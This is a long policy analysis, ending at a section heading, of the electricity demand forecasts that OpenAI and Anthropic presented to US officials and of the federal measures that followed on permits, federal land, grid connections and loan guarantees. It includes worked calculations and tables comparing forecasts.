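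But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about 2029, when most of the Stargate sites are due to be complete. OpenAI's record supports Koomey's point that prediction is hard. Its forecast of computing costs rose from $150 billion to $750 billion in ten months. The first forecast was too low, but a later one could be too high, and OpenAI might discover this only after signing contracts.

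## Requests for power: Anthropic's 50 gigawatts and OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

OpenAI took its forecasts to the White House in September 2024, four months before Trump announced Stargate there. Altman and other technology executives met Biden administration officials to discuss infrastructure, and OpenAI then sent the officials a document arguing for data centres that would each use 5 gigawatts. One such site would need about as much power as almost 3 million homes, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout*. Data Center Dynamics reported that it would have as much capacity as Azure, Microsoft's entire worldwide cloud service.

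Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of these 5-gigawatt sites. He told Bloomberg that, "as an engineer", he didn't believe the plan was feasible, and certainly not soon enough to matter for national security. Constellation sells electricity to technology companies, so he had little reason to understate demand. John Ketchum of NextEra Energy, another power company, thought parts of the country could fit a 1-gigawatt site, but that a place for a 5-gigawatt one would be hard to find.

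### Forty thousand jobs

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), which contains the analysis behind the pitch, describes a campus that would hold 2 million AI chips, cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year. That November, OpenAI (2024) told a federal agency that building and running such a campus could create or support about 40,000 jobs and add $17–20 billion to a state's GDP.

Few of those people would work at the data centre. For Texas, OpenAI estimated 48,279 jobs once the site was open, with 4,000 on site, 27,933 at suppliers such as power companies, and 16,346 that depend on what all these workers spend. The on-site number assumes 80 employees per 100 megawatts. The others come from an input-output model, which traces a company's spending through the economy using tables of what each industry buys from the others. Such models assume that spare workers are available, so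 hiring an electrician for a data centre doesn't take one away from a housing project. A year later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer estimated that the company's plans would need 20% of the country's existing tradespeople, such as electricians and mechanics (Lehane, 2025). At that scale, many of the construction workers would have to come from other projects.

The site would add $20.4 billion a year to Texas's GDP, but only a fifth of that would be pay. Much of the rest would be profit for the owners, who may live outside Texas.

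In July 2025 OpenAI estimated that building and operating 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity would create over 100,000 jobs. An earlier figure was 40,000 for 5 gigawatts, but OpenAI's 2024 analysis counted construction and operation jobs separately. Adding the two gives about 93,000 for Texas, so most of the increase may come from combining them.

Of the five steps, OpenAI took the first for granted in this analysis, writing only that "computational demand trends" pointed to 5 gigawatts. It concentrated on the fourth, arguing that the world's infrastructure funds had $175 billion to invest and that the money would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. The jobs figures are relevant to the second step, but they measure spending in a state rather than AI's value to its users, and a steelworks of the same cost would produce the same kind of figures.

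In a November 2024 blueprint, OpenAI (2024) proposed creating economic zones with faster permitting, starting a transmission programme on the scale of the interstate highways, and using the Navy's experience with small reactors.

### From one training run to 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published that July, is more explicit about scaling. Anthropic wrote that public data and its own research show capabilities growing "predictably" with the compute and energy used in training. It then worked up from a single model:

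1. One training run at the frontier will need a 2-gigawatt data centre in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028.
2. A handful of American companies will each need such capacity, which makes 20–25 gigawatts for training.
3. Inference will use about as much again, or more.

This gives 40–50 gigawatts, and Anthropic settled on "at least 50" for American AI by 2028.

Everything rests on the first line, for which Anthropic cited its own projections without publishing the calculation. The general logic is simple, though. The power that a training run needs is

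P = C / (t × e)

where C is the training compute, t the length of the run, and e the number of operations that the chips perform per unit of energy. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. If runs stay the same length, power grows by 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9 times a year. In practice it has only doubled annually, probably in part because developers let runs go on for longer. Anthropic's step from 2 to 5 gigawatts, a factor of 2.5, lies between the two rates.

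Anthropic cited little outside support for the 5-gigawatt figure, only a think tank's report and a law firm's article about what "leading AI companies" expected. The article appeared about two weeks after the press reported OpenAI's pitch, so it may partly repeat the forecast in that pitch.

Anthropic also made a top-down estimate from forecasts of all AI or data-centre demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted 56 gigawatts for AI in the United States by 2028. RAND, a policy research organisation, had predicted 117 gigawatts worldwide, of which the American share might be about half. These figures agree well with Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, but they too depend on continued growth in chip production, so all the estimates would be wrong if that growth stopped.

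By late 2026 the single 5-gigawatt site looked further off than the 50-gigawatt total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic first among working sites, with about 1.04 gigawatts for its computers. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to become the largest, with about 2.3 gigawatts for computers in 2028, or roughly 3 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment. The ranking leaves out projects where construction hasn't started, which is presumably why OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease is missing, but a site where construction hasn't started is unlikely to supply 5 gigawatts by 2028.

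Anthropic could still use 5 gigawatts for one model by linking several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites. The forecast could then still prove correct, but the policy case would be somewhat weaker, because Anthropic justified its most unusual requests by the need to deliver enormous amounts of power to a few particular places.

### Federal land and emergency powers

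Anthropic was most specific about timing, and put dates to the third step of the argument. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build, so one that opens in 2028 needs its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten on average.

To save time, Anthropic suggested that the government lease military and Energy Department land in the western states to data-centre developers. Projects on federal land need no state or local zoning permit, but they do need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Anthropic thought the government could speed up this review by studying the general effects of data centres before anyone chose a site. Agencies could also exempt some kinds of work and adopt faster rules for projects that matter to national security.

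The proposals for power lines would also bypass the states. Under a 2005 law, the Energy Department can enter a partnership with a private builder and approve a line in place of state regulators. Anthropic wanted the department to use this authority for short lines of several dozen miles, with developers rather than households paying.

Anthropic hoped that utilities, with help from the government, would cut the wait for grid connections to two or three years. It also described two laws the government could use to compel them if they did not. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise orders for goods and services for the sake of national defence. Anthropic proposed using it only for frontier training sites that had no other way to connect. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden increase in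 demand, and renew the order every 90 days. In this case, the increase would come from the developers themselves. A priority order would also not add grid capacity, at least at first, so other customers in the queue would wait longer.

Anthropic presented these measures as options to consider and acknowledged that they could be costly or politically difficult. It based the fourth step on national security and the speed at which China builds. The second step is largely missing, because Anthropic did not estimate what the resulting AI would earn. One passage hints at doubts about that step. Makers of transformers and circuit breakers were wary of expanding in case AI's demand for power weakened, even though they stood to gain from the boom, and Anthropic suggested loan guarantees to reassure them.

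### The electron gap

OpenAI based its next requests on China's growth in generating capacity rather than on the power needed for a training run. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. OpenAI called the difference between the two countries the "Electron Gap". On 27 October Lehane wrote to the White House science office that the United States had added 51 gigawatts in 2024, and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

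Lehane muddled the comparison when he wrote that China's additions were more than half of global electricity growth and that the United States had contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12% cannot be a share of the world's new capacity, because the world total would then be 425 gigawatts, less than the 429 gigawatts that China alone added. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a summary released the same day, correctly described the 51 gigawatts as about an eighth of China's increase. The shares of global growth probably refer to electricity consumption rather than capacity.

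Capacity is also a poor measure of what a power source delivers, because it is the most that a plant can produce at one moment. A solar farm, for example, produces nothing at night. The capacity factor is a plant's average output as a share of its maximum. The table below applies rough capacity factors to rounded official statistics for 2024. The American total is 2 gigawatts below OpenAI's figure.

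| New capacity in 2024 | China: GW added | Capacity factor | Average output, GW | US: GW added | Capacity factor | Average output, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 278 | 14% | 39 | 30 | 24% | 7 |
| Wind | 80 | 24% | 19 | 5 | 34% | 2 |
| Coal and gas | 54 | 50% | 27 | 2.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 18 | 49% | 9 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| Batteries | not counted | – | – | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 430 | 22% | 94 | 49 | 23% | 11 |

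In terms of average output, China's 430 gigawatts of new capacity come to about 94 gigawatts. The US figure falls by a similar proportion, because most of what China built was solar and most of what the United States built was solar and batteries. China still added more than eight times as much as the United States, or about 7.5 times as much if its new coal and gas plants have a capacity factor of only 30%. OpenAI's ratio is therefore roughly the same on either measure, but the absolute difference falls from about 380 gigawatts to just over 80.

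The ratio alone does not show that the United States lacks electricity for AI, because a shortage depends on how a country's supply compares with its own demand. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and most of its new supply goes to factories, homes and transport. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the growth of American demand at 2.8% in 2024, or about 110 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours). The American plants in the table would produce nearly 100 TWh a year, so new supply almost kept pace with new demand in 2024, before allowing for plants that closed. OpenAI's case rests on the possibility that supply might not keep pace if demand grew much faster.

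OpenAI cited ChatGPT's usage as evidence for faster growth. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and the number of messages was doubling every eight months, which OpenAI took as "validating the importance of compute investment". These figures partly support the second step, though most users paid nothing. In these documents, neither company tries to show that more compute yields more capable AI. Both focus mainly on the fourth step, which they present in terms of rivalry between democratic and authoritarian systems, and OpenAI moved directly from there to its requests.

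Those on energy resemble Anthropic's. In September OpenAI wanted priority under the Defense Production Act for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment. Lehane asked for quicker environmental reviews, firmer deadlines for grid connections, and a rule like the one in Texas that lets a large customer connect before the grid upgrades are complete if it agrees to cut its use when power is short. (The letter also sought tax credits, loans and federal rules to override state AI laws.)

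### What 100 gigawatts a year would supply

OpenAI's target of 100 gigawatts a year is twice the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic thought all American AI would need by 2028. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted capacity for AI, while OpenAI counted new plants for the whole economy. Lehane wrote that the 100 gigawatts would cover ordinary demand, replacements for retiring plants, and AI, but didn't say how much each would need.

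With the same mix of plants as in 2024, 100 gigawatts of new capacity would produce about 23 gigawatts on average, or 200 TWh a year. Forecasts differ on whether the country needs that much. The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by a little over 420 TWh in the five years to 2030, which OpenAI's target would supply in just over two years. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) forecast much faster growth in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They expect data centres to add 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and they infer from the forecasts of the North American grid-reliability body that all other uses will add 926 TWh. Together that is about 230 TWh a year, slightly more than OpenAI's target would supply.

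Even on the higher forecast, data centres account for only a third of the growth. They would need about 38 of the 100 gigawatts, again assuming the 2024 mix. OpenAI used AI to justify the programme, but most of the output would go to other uses. That may be good policy, and it would reduce the loss if AI demand fell short, but it makes rivalry in AI a weak reason for the size of the target.

AI developers could also get power more cheaply by using the grid's spare capacity. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That is equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would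 already be doing this if it were easy. Answering users' queries is harder to postpone than training, but OpenAI evidently regards the idea as workable for training, since it offered in September 2025 to take training runs offline at short notice in return for faster connections.

### Demand in 2026

AI's actual power consumption is hard to observe because companies rarely disclose it. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling, which is roughly the peak demand of New York State. Actual consumption was lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once.

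Epoch AI surveyed 99 large AI data centres and counted 15.7 gigawatts for their computers. In December 2026 it estimated that the survey covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. That implies about 34 gigawatts worldwide, or 41–51 with cooling and other overheads. If the United States has between half and three quarters of this, its AI capacity at the end of 2026 was roughly 20–40 gigawatts. This estimate is very uncertain because the survey's coverage could be as low as 30% or as high as 79%.

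Anthropic's 50 gigawatts by 2028 looks reasonable against these numbers and may even prove low. Ostrovsky says data-centre power requirements have roughly doubled each year, and calculates that American AI could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. Ostrovsky also thinks supply will "probably" keep up, because electricity costs so much less than chips that a developer who can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

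Capacity figures overstate electricity consumption here as well. Smith and colleagues estimate that all American data centres, most of them not built for AI, used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their growth rates imply about 300 TWh in 2026, an average draw of 34 gigawatts. Quartz (2026) reported that 451 Research, a unit of S&P Global, forecast 75.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand for the same year. Both figures can be right if data centres draw a little under half of the power they have arranged for. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their grid connection capacity, because operators keep some spare for failures and maintenance.

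The same correction applies to Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts. Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 464 TWh in 2028, an average of 53 gigawatts, which would require about 106 gigawatts of connections. If AI accounts for half of this demand, it will need about 53 gigawatts of connections but use only half that on average. Anthropic's figure is a fair estimate of the connections AI will need, but about double its likely average consumption.

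### Why the forecasts disagree

Published forecasts differ much less once they are converted to the same unit. The table below does this for five forecasts for 2030, all covering American data centres of every kind. Smith and colleagues report the IEA's figure, from April 2025, and the range from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives another forecast.

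| Forecast for 2030 | As published | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | about 430 TWh | 49 GW |
| BloombergNEF | 118 GW | 59 GW, if half used |
| 451 Research | 134 GW | 67 GW, if half used |
| Smith and colleagues | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) |
| EPRI | 390–800 TWh | 45–91 GW |

The remaining difference is a factor of about two, and most of it comes from method. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) compares the approaches. The Berkeley laboratory multiplies the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship by the power each uses, and the IEA extends this method to the world. EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects, then assumes how many of them developers will finish.

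Forecasts based on announced projects have risen as developers have announced more of them. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% in seven months, mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts. EPRI's range rose by 60% in two years, also because of new projects. By contrast, the IEA's projection for the world hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although investment boomed. The IEA explains in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make the steepest near-term scenarios less likely.

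Requests for power can overstate how much electricity data centres will use. Some developers apply before they have a tenant or a loan, hoping to sell the site later. Others want one data centre but apply to several utilities and accept the first offer. If a developer who needs 1 gigawatt applies to three utilities, and each adds the full amount to its forecast, together they will have forecast 3 gigawatts of demand. If the finished site draws half of its connection on average, it will use only half a gigawatt. Utilities often can't see each other's applications, so nobody knows how common this double counting is. If any of the losing bidders for a Stargate site had already asked for power, their requests may have stayed in a utility's forecast.

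The IEA also warns that data centre developers often request larger connections than they need at first and fill them gradually. Only about a fifth of the US projects designed to generate their own power from gas had begun to clear land or build.

Counting chips avoids these problems but has its own. Smith and colleagues found that recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 were up to half lower than earlier ones, even as expected revenue rose, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Lacking better data, they assigned the world's entire supply of custom AI chips to the United States in their main estimate, although Google runs some of its own abroad. They also had to guess how heavily the servers are used. Raising average use for inference from 20% to 30%, and idle power by the same amount, increases the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh with the same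 number of chips.

Past forecasts have been both too low and too high. In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric expected AI to need 14–19 gigawatts worldwide by 2028, but Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was already well above that. Berkeley's December 2024 report was slightly too high, as consumption that year turned out to be at the low end of its range. The IEA was the most accurate over the short term, correctly projecting that global data-centre demand would grow by 17% in 2025.

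A forecast of electricity demand that is too high can raise prices before anyone builds the data centre. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, where the grid operator sets some prices years ahead based on expected demand, wholesale electricity cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year before. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers blame the operator's forecasts rather than any actual rise in consumption. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

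## What the US government granted on permits, land and grid access

The federal government has only partial control over the building of data centres. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a study of power and permitting from Joe Biden's last days as president, notes that federal agencies generally don't regulate AI data centres as such. A developer on private land needs zoning permits from a city or county, and electricity from a utility that the state supervises. Federal law matters mainly when builders fill a wetland, use federal land or money, or need certain power lines or air permits. Washington could therefore offer quicker reviews under its own laws, sites on its own land, loans, and new rules for the interstate grid. It offered all of these between 2024 and 2026, with uneven results.

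### The 2024 meeting and Biden's order

The White House (2024) listed twelve guests from outside government for the meeting of 12 September 2024, which preceded OpenAI's pitch. They included Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Eleven of the twelve represented technology or power companies, and the other ran the research body EPRI. In October, non-profit groups joined a White House session on grid software (White House, 2024).

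On the day of the September meeting, the administration set up a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure to coordinate policy across agencies. It mostly offered help with existing procedures, and developers still had to complete every step. The Permitting Council, a federal body that tracks large projects, would draw up timetables for agencies' decisions. The Energy Department would point developers to loans, tax credits and closed coal plants that still had grid connections. The White House justified the effort mainly on national security grounds, and also mentioned jobs for pipefitters and electricians.

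Biden went further on 14 January 2025 with an order on AI infrastructure. He told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on their own land and lease them for "frontier" data centres, meaning ones that could train a model at or near the state of the art. The order set no minimum power capacity. Agencies would give priority to permits for these sites, which were meant to be running by the end of 2027.

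In return, a developer had to pay the full cost of the site and bring enough new clean power to match its consumption hour by hour. It also had to meet security standards for its buildings and model weights (the trained parameters) and accept evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed there.

The assessment that accompanied the order gives America's "preeminence in frontier AI models" as the reason for acting, which is an argument about competition. It contains no scaling law, and it presents the 2.4-fold annual growth in the cost of training leading models as a barrier to new companies. The scaling premise is still implicit, since a special class of site for frontier training makes sense only if frontier models need exceptional amounts of compute.

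The assessment partly supports the companies' claims about delays. Power projects that came online in 2023 had typically waited five years after requesting a grid connection, and a full environmental impact statement took about four. But the assessment puts the average for a new transmission line at four years, while Anthropic later gave a figure of more than ten. It adds that developers can usually seek their approvals in parallel, so the waits can overlap.

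### More projects and fewer conditions

On 23 July 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and signed a new one on data-centre permitting. A data centre qualifies for help if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, a fiftieth of the power needed for the campus that OpenAI had pitched. It can be on private land and need not train frontier models. Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve such sites can also qualify, for example if the sponsor commits at least $500 million.

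The order told agencies to find or create exemptions from full NEPA review for work with little environmental effect. Agencies also presume that federal money alone does not trigger a NEPA review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. The Permitting Council can put a qualifying project on a public timetable. A county can still refuse zoning, and a gas plant still needs an air permit. The order also asked the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, guarantees and tax incentives.

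The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day. The plan opens by arguing that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and it contrasts China's fast-growing grid with stagnant American capacity. This argument resembles the scaling premise because it treats size as an advantage, but it concerns competition over markets and standards, and would hold even if larger models were no better than smaller ones.

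Biden's conditions ended with his order. Trump's list of power sources for data centres includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal energy, but not wind or solar. The Action Plan still calls for secure data centres for military use and for keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of AI infrastructure, but it sets no general security standard for developers who lease federal land. It also calls for a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models in cooperation with developers, but does not make these evaluations a condition for receiving land or permits.

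Dropping the evaluation rule had little immediate effect, because it covered only models developed on federal sites and no such site had opened. But Biden's order had required developers who received help with compute to have the resulting models evaluated, and none of the later measures did. The government also gave up some leverage, since a developer who wants a lease has more reason to accept evaluations than one who has already built a data center.

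Other agencies followed the new policy. The Environmental Protection Agency discussed faster permits with data-centre companies at the White House in September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *EPA Leads AI Roundtable at White House* (2025). It had already announced that it would let builders start some work before they had an air permit, which Lehane called "a positive first step". In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers named data centres in a general permit for filling small areas of wetland. A developer who qualifies can avoid an individual permit, which takes 18 to 24 months according to the Biden assessment. But the general permit covers at most half an acre, so it is of limited use to a campus of several hundred acres.

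### Sites on federal land, and loans

The Trump administration continued the federal land programme. In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centres and kept the aim of having some operating by the end of 2027.

The schedule has slipped at Paducah, Kentucky, the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus that the investment company Brookfield will develop, with 2 gigawatts of new gas power and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries from NextEra Energy. Private investors will pay for the project, which will cost more than $100 billion. The department asked for offers in November 2025, chose its partners by July 2026 and expects construction to finish in 2031.

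Federal land has not yet saved developers much time. Crusoe put up two buildings on private land at Abilene within twelve months. Developers may still need state approval on a federal site. Kentucky's utility regulator, for example, must approve the agreement to supply Paducah with power. The Department of Energy expects 600 permanent jobs at Paducah, or 33 per 100 megawatts, whereas OpenAI assumed 80 per 100 megawatts in its estimate for Texas.

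ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes similar plans for another former enrichment plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio. In South Carolina, the department has chosen the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) puts the planned power supply there at 2 gigawatts. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department invited proposals for two parcels but turned them all down for the time being. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that the department wanted to concentrate on completing and signing the leases for Paducah and Portsmouth. Those two projects, the most advanced, still lacked final leases 16 months after the list of 16 sites.

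Energy secretary Chris Wright said the Paducah project would help "ensure the United States wins the AI race", and also spoke of jobs and cheaper electricity. Another motive may be to overcome growing local opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Federal land suits that purpose because it is not subject to local zoning.

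The Energy Department has also financed power projects that it links to AI. In October 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by American Electric Power, a utility that is rebuilding about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. A month later it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation had announced the restart in September 2024, after Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, so the loan probably reduced the project's cost rather than making it possible. Both borrowers are power companies, and taxpayers lose money only if one defaults.

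### The grid

Anthropic wanted to cut the wait for a grid connection to two or three years. Shortening the wait has proved harder than leasing land, because the president can't order it alone. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission, and states have traditionally decided how customers connect.

On 23 October 2025 Wright used a legal power to make FERC consider a national rule for connecting customers that need more than 20 megawatts to the grid. The rule might allow customers who agreed to cut their consumption when power was short to have their connection studied within 60 days. It might also require large customers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed, perhaps with credits that repaid them over time.

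On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules for large customers or propose new ones, declining to write one rule for all of them. It asked for faster studies, services for customers who can reduce demand, and safeguards against shifting costs to others. According to FERC, each operator may decide for itself what counts as a large customer, and states keep their authority over retail rates and the siting of power plants. The orders don't apply to most of Texas, where Stargate has its only working site, because the state's main grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

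FERC said its reasons were "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", national security, and bringing back manufacturing jobs. It did not discuss whether more compute yields better AI.

Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that the orders did less than the administration wanted. Lehane had welcomed Wright's proposal because it would have FERC "assert jurisdiction and create standardized rules". The lawyers Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, wrote that FERC did neither broadly. FERC may have been cautious for legal reasons. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) compares the orders with earlier proceedings in which FERC dealt with companies one at a time, which exposed it to less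 litigation than a national rule would.

Progress has been slowest in the region with the highest demand, the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states where PJM runs the grid and wholesale prices had risen steeply. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer four kinds of service to data centres that share a site with a power plant. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes one that lets a data centre connect before the grid upgrades are complete, provided that PJM can interrupt its supply until then. This is close to the Texas rule that Lehane had asked for. Gulstone and colleagues noted that none of the four services was final six months later.

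PJM had planned to buy backstop supplies because the growth of data centres had left it short of reserves, but in the autumn FERC approved only part of the plan, and PJM postponed the auction. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, says FERC's objections stemmed from the question of who would pay. On 9 October FERC rejected most of a separate plan that would have let PJM curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

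The operators' answers to the June orders were due on 17 August, but they could seek a pause of up to 90 days, according to NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation for state consumer advocates. They filed in mid-November, which suggests that they used nearly all of it. Five operators submitted proposals, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM's would study new power plants and large customers together in one year-long review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). That is six times the 60 days that Wright had suggested for flexible customers, and the study is only part of the wait for a connection.

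Much of the delay comes from a dispute over who pays for grid upgrades, since somebody still has to pay for a line if the data centre it was built for never opens. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not settle the question, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. The Energy Department, which had asked for speed, told FERC in October that PJM should track delayed and cancelled projects so that PJM can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, calls such a filing rare.

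FERC commissioner David Rosner favours agreements that keep these costs away from households when a planned data centre is not built. If developers have to pay instead, cancelling will cost them more, so a rule that protects consumers would also lock developers more tightly into their contracts.

### How far the companies shaped these measures

The table sets five of the companies' requests against what they had received by early December 2026.

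| Request | Main federal response | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leases on federal land (Anthropic) | Biden's and Trump's orders, and a list of 16 sites | Developer chosen at Paducah, a similar project at Portsmouth, lease talks at Savannah River |
| Faster environmental reviews (both) | Trump's order for AI projects above 100 MW | Exemptions and deadlines, with state and local permits unchanged |
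| National rules for connecting large customers (OpenAI) | FERC's orders to six grid operators | Five sets of regional proposals and no national rule |
| Connection before upgrades are complete (OpenAI) | FERC's December 2025 order to PJM | Terms not final in June 2026 |
| Loans for transmission lines (OpenAI) | $1.6 billion guarantee for American Electric Power | Granted before Lehane's letter |

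Several requests closely match official measures, but often the measure came first, so the request could not have prompted it. Anthropic proposed leasing federal land in July 2025, six months after Biden had ordered it. Lehane sent his letter four days after Wright's proposal to FERC. Both companies were endorsing policies already under way. They had good reason to, since public support can help an official defend a measure and push it further.

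Companies may have had more influence through earlier contacts. Altman and Amodei attended the September 2024 meeting, and Biden's task force then worked with companies on particular projects. By January 2025, the official case for action included the companies' own projections. After listing public forecasts of electricity demand, the White House assessment adds that "internal forecasts by leading AI developers suggest even greater power usage". In March 2025, OpenAI sent proposals to the White House office drafting the Action Plan. Wright's idea of a 60-day study for flexible customers fits well with OpenAI's September offer to interrupt training runs.

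It also fits what grid specialists had long recommended. Much of the programme has other origins. Congress set time limits for environmental reviews in 2023. FERC opened its case on data centres beside power plants in PJM in February 2025, eight months before Wright's proposal. The Energy Department was looking for new uses for Paducah, where the enrichment plant closed in 2013 and the clean-up may last until 2065. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said he had personally lobbied Wright for the project there.

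Official accounts of the meetings list who came and what the government decided, but not who proposed each measure. Even if a measure closely matched the wording of a company's proposal, that would be weak evidence that the company was its source, because companies, agencies and think tanks draw on the same laws and often the same experts. The evidence better supports the conclusion that developers supplied many of the arguments for acting quickly and some of the numbers than the conclusion that they wrote the policy.

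AI developers got results fastest where the president could act alone. Biden signed his order four months after the meeting with executives, and Trump signed his six months into his term. At FERC, by contrast, utilities, states and consumer advocates could file objections. More than a year after Wright's request, the commission was still considering regional proposals.

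## Who guarantees the debt: the federal backstop dispute and Nvidia's guarantee

A developer with a site, a permit and a grid connection still has to borrow most of the cost of a data centre. Its lenders want to know whether the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years and what they could sell if the tenant stopped paying, whereas its engineers want to know whether more chips will train a better model.

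Chips make poor security for a long loan because they lose value within a few years. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for chips, the borrower repays it in equal parts over ten years, and the resale value of the chips falls by 30% a year. After four years the borrower owes $6 billion and the chips are worth $2.4 billion. Rapid progress widens this gap because better new chips push down the price of old ones. The data center building lasts far longer, but its value also depends on somebody wanting to run chips in it. A bank that doubts the tenant will keep paying will charge more interest and lend less, unless someone with better credit guarantees the debt.

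### How a guarantee lowers the interest rate

Suppose the owner of a data centre borrows $10 billion for one year. The bank could earn 4% on government bonds instead. It thinks the tenant has a 5% chance of failing, in which case the bank would recover only 40% of the loan. To expect the same return as on the bonds, it must charge a rate r such that

0.95 × (1 + r) + 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.04

The solution is about 7.4%. With a guarantee from the government, the bank gets its money in either case and can charge 4%.

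| | No guarantee | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 7.4% | 4% |
| Interest for the year | $737 million | $400 million |
| Bank receives if the tenant fails | $4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Guarantor pays if the tenant fails | – | $6.4 billion |

The owner saves $337 million in interest in the 95% of cases where it pays, which averages $320 million across all cases. The guarantor has a 5% chance of paying $6.4 billion, an expected loss of $320 million. The guarantee therefore transfers the risk to the guarantor without reducing it. Unless the guarantor charges a $320 million fee to cover its expected loss, it is subsidizing the owner, and if it charges nothing, the subsidy doesn't appear in any budget until a tenant fails.

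A guarantee also lets the owner borrow more. A bank that would lend only $6 billion against a $10 billion data centre might lend $9 billion if a third party guaranteed the debt. The owner's stake then falls from $4 billion to $1 billion, so the owner can build four data centres instead of one and has less to lose on each.

### Friar's remark and the retraction

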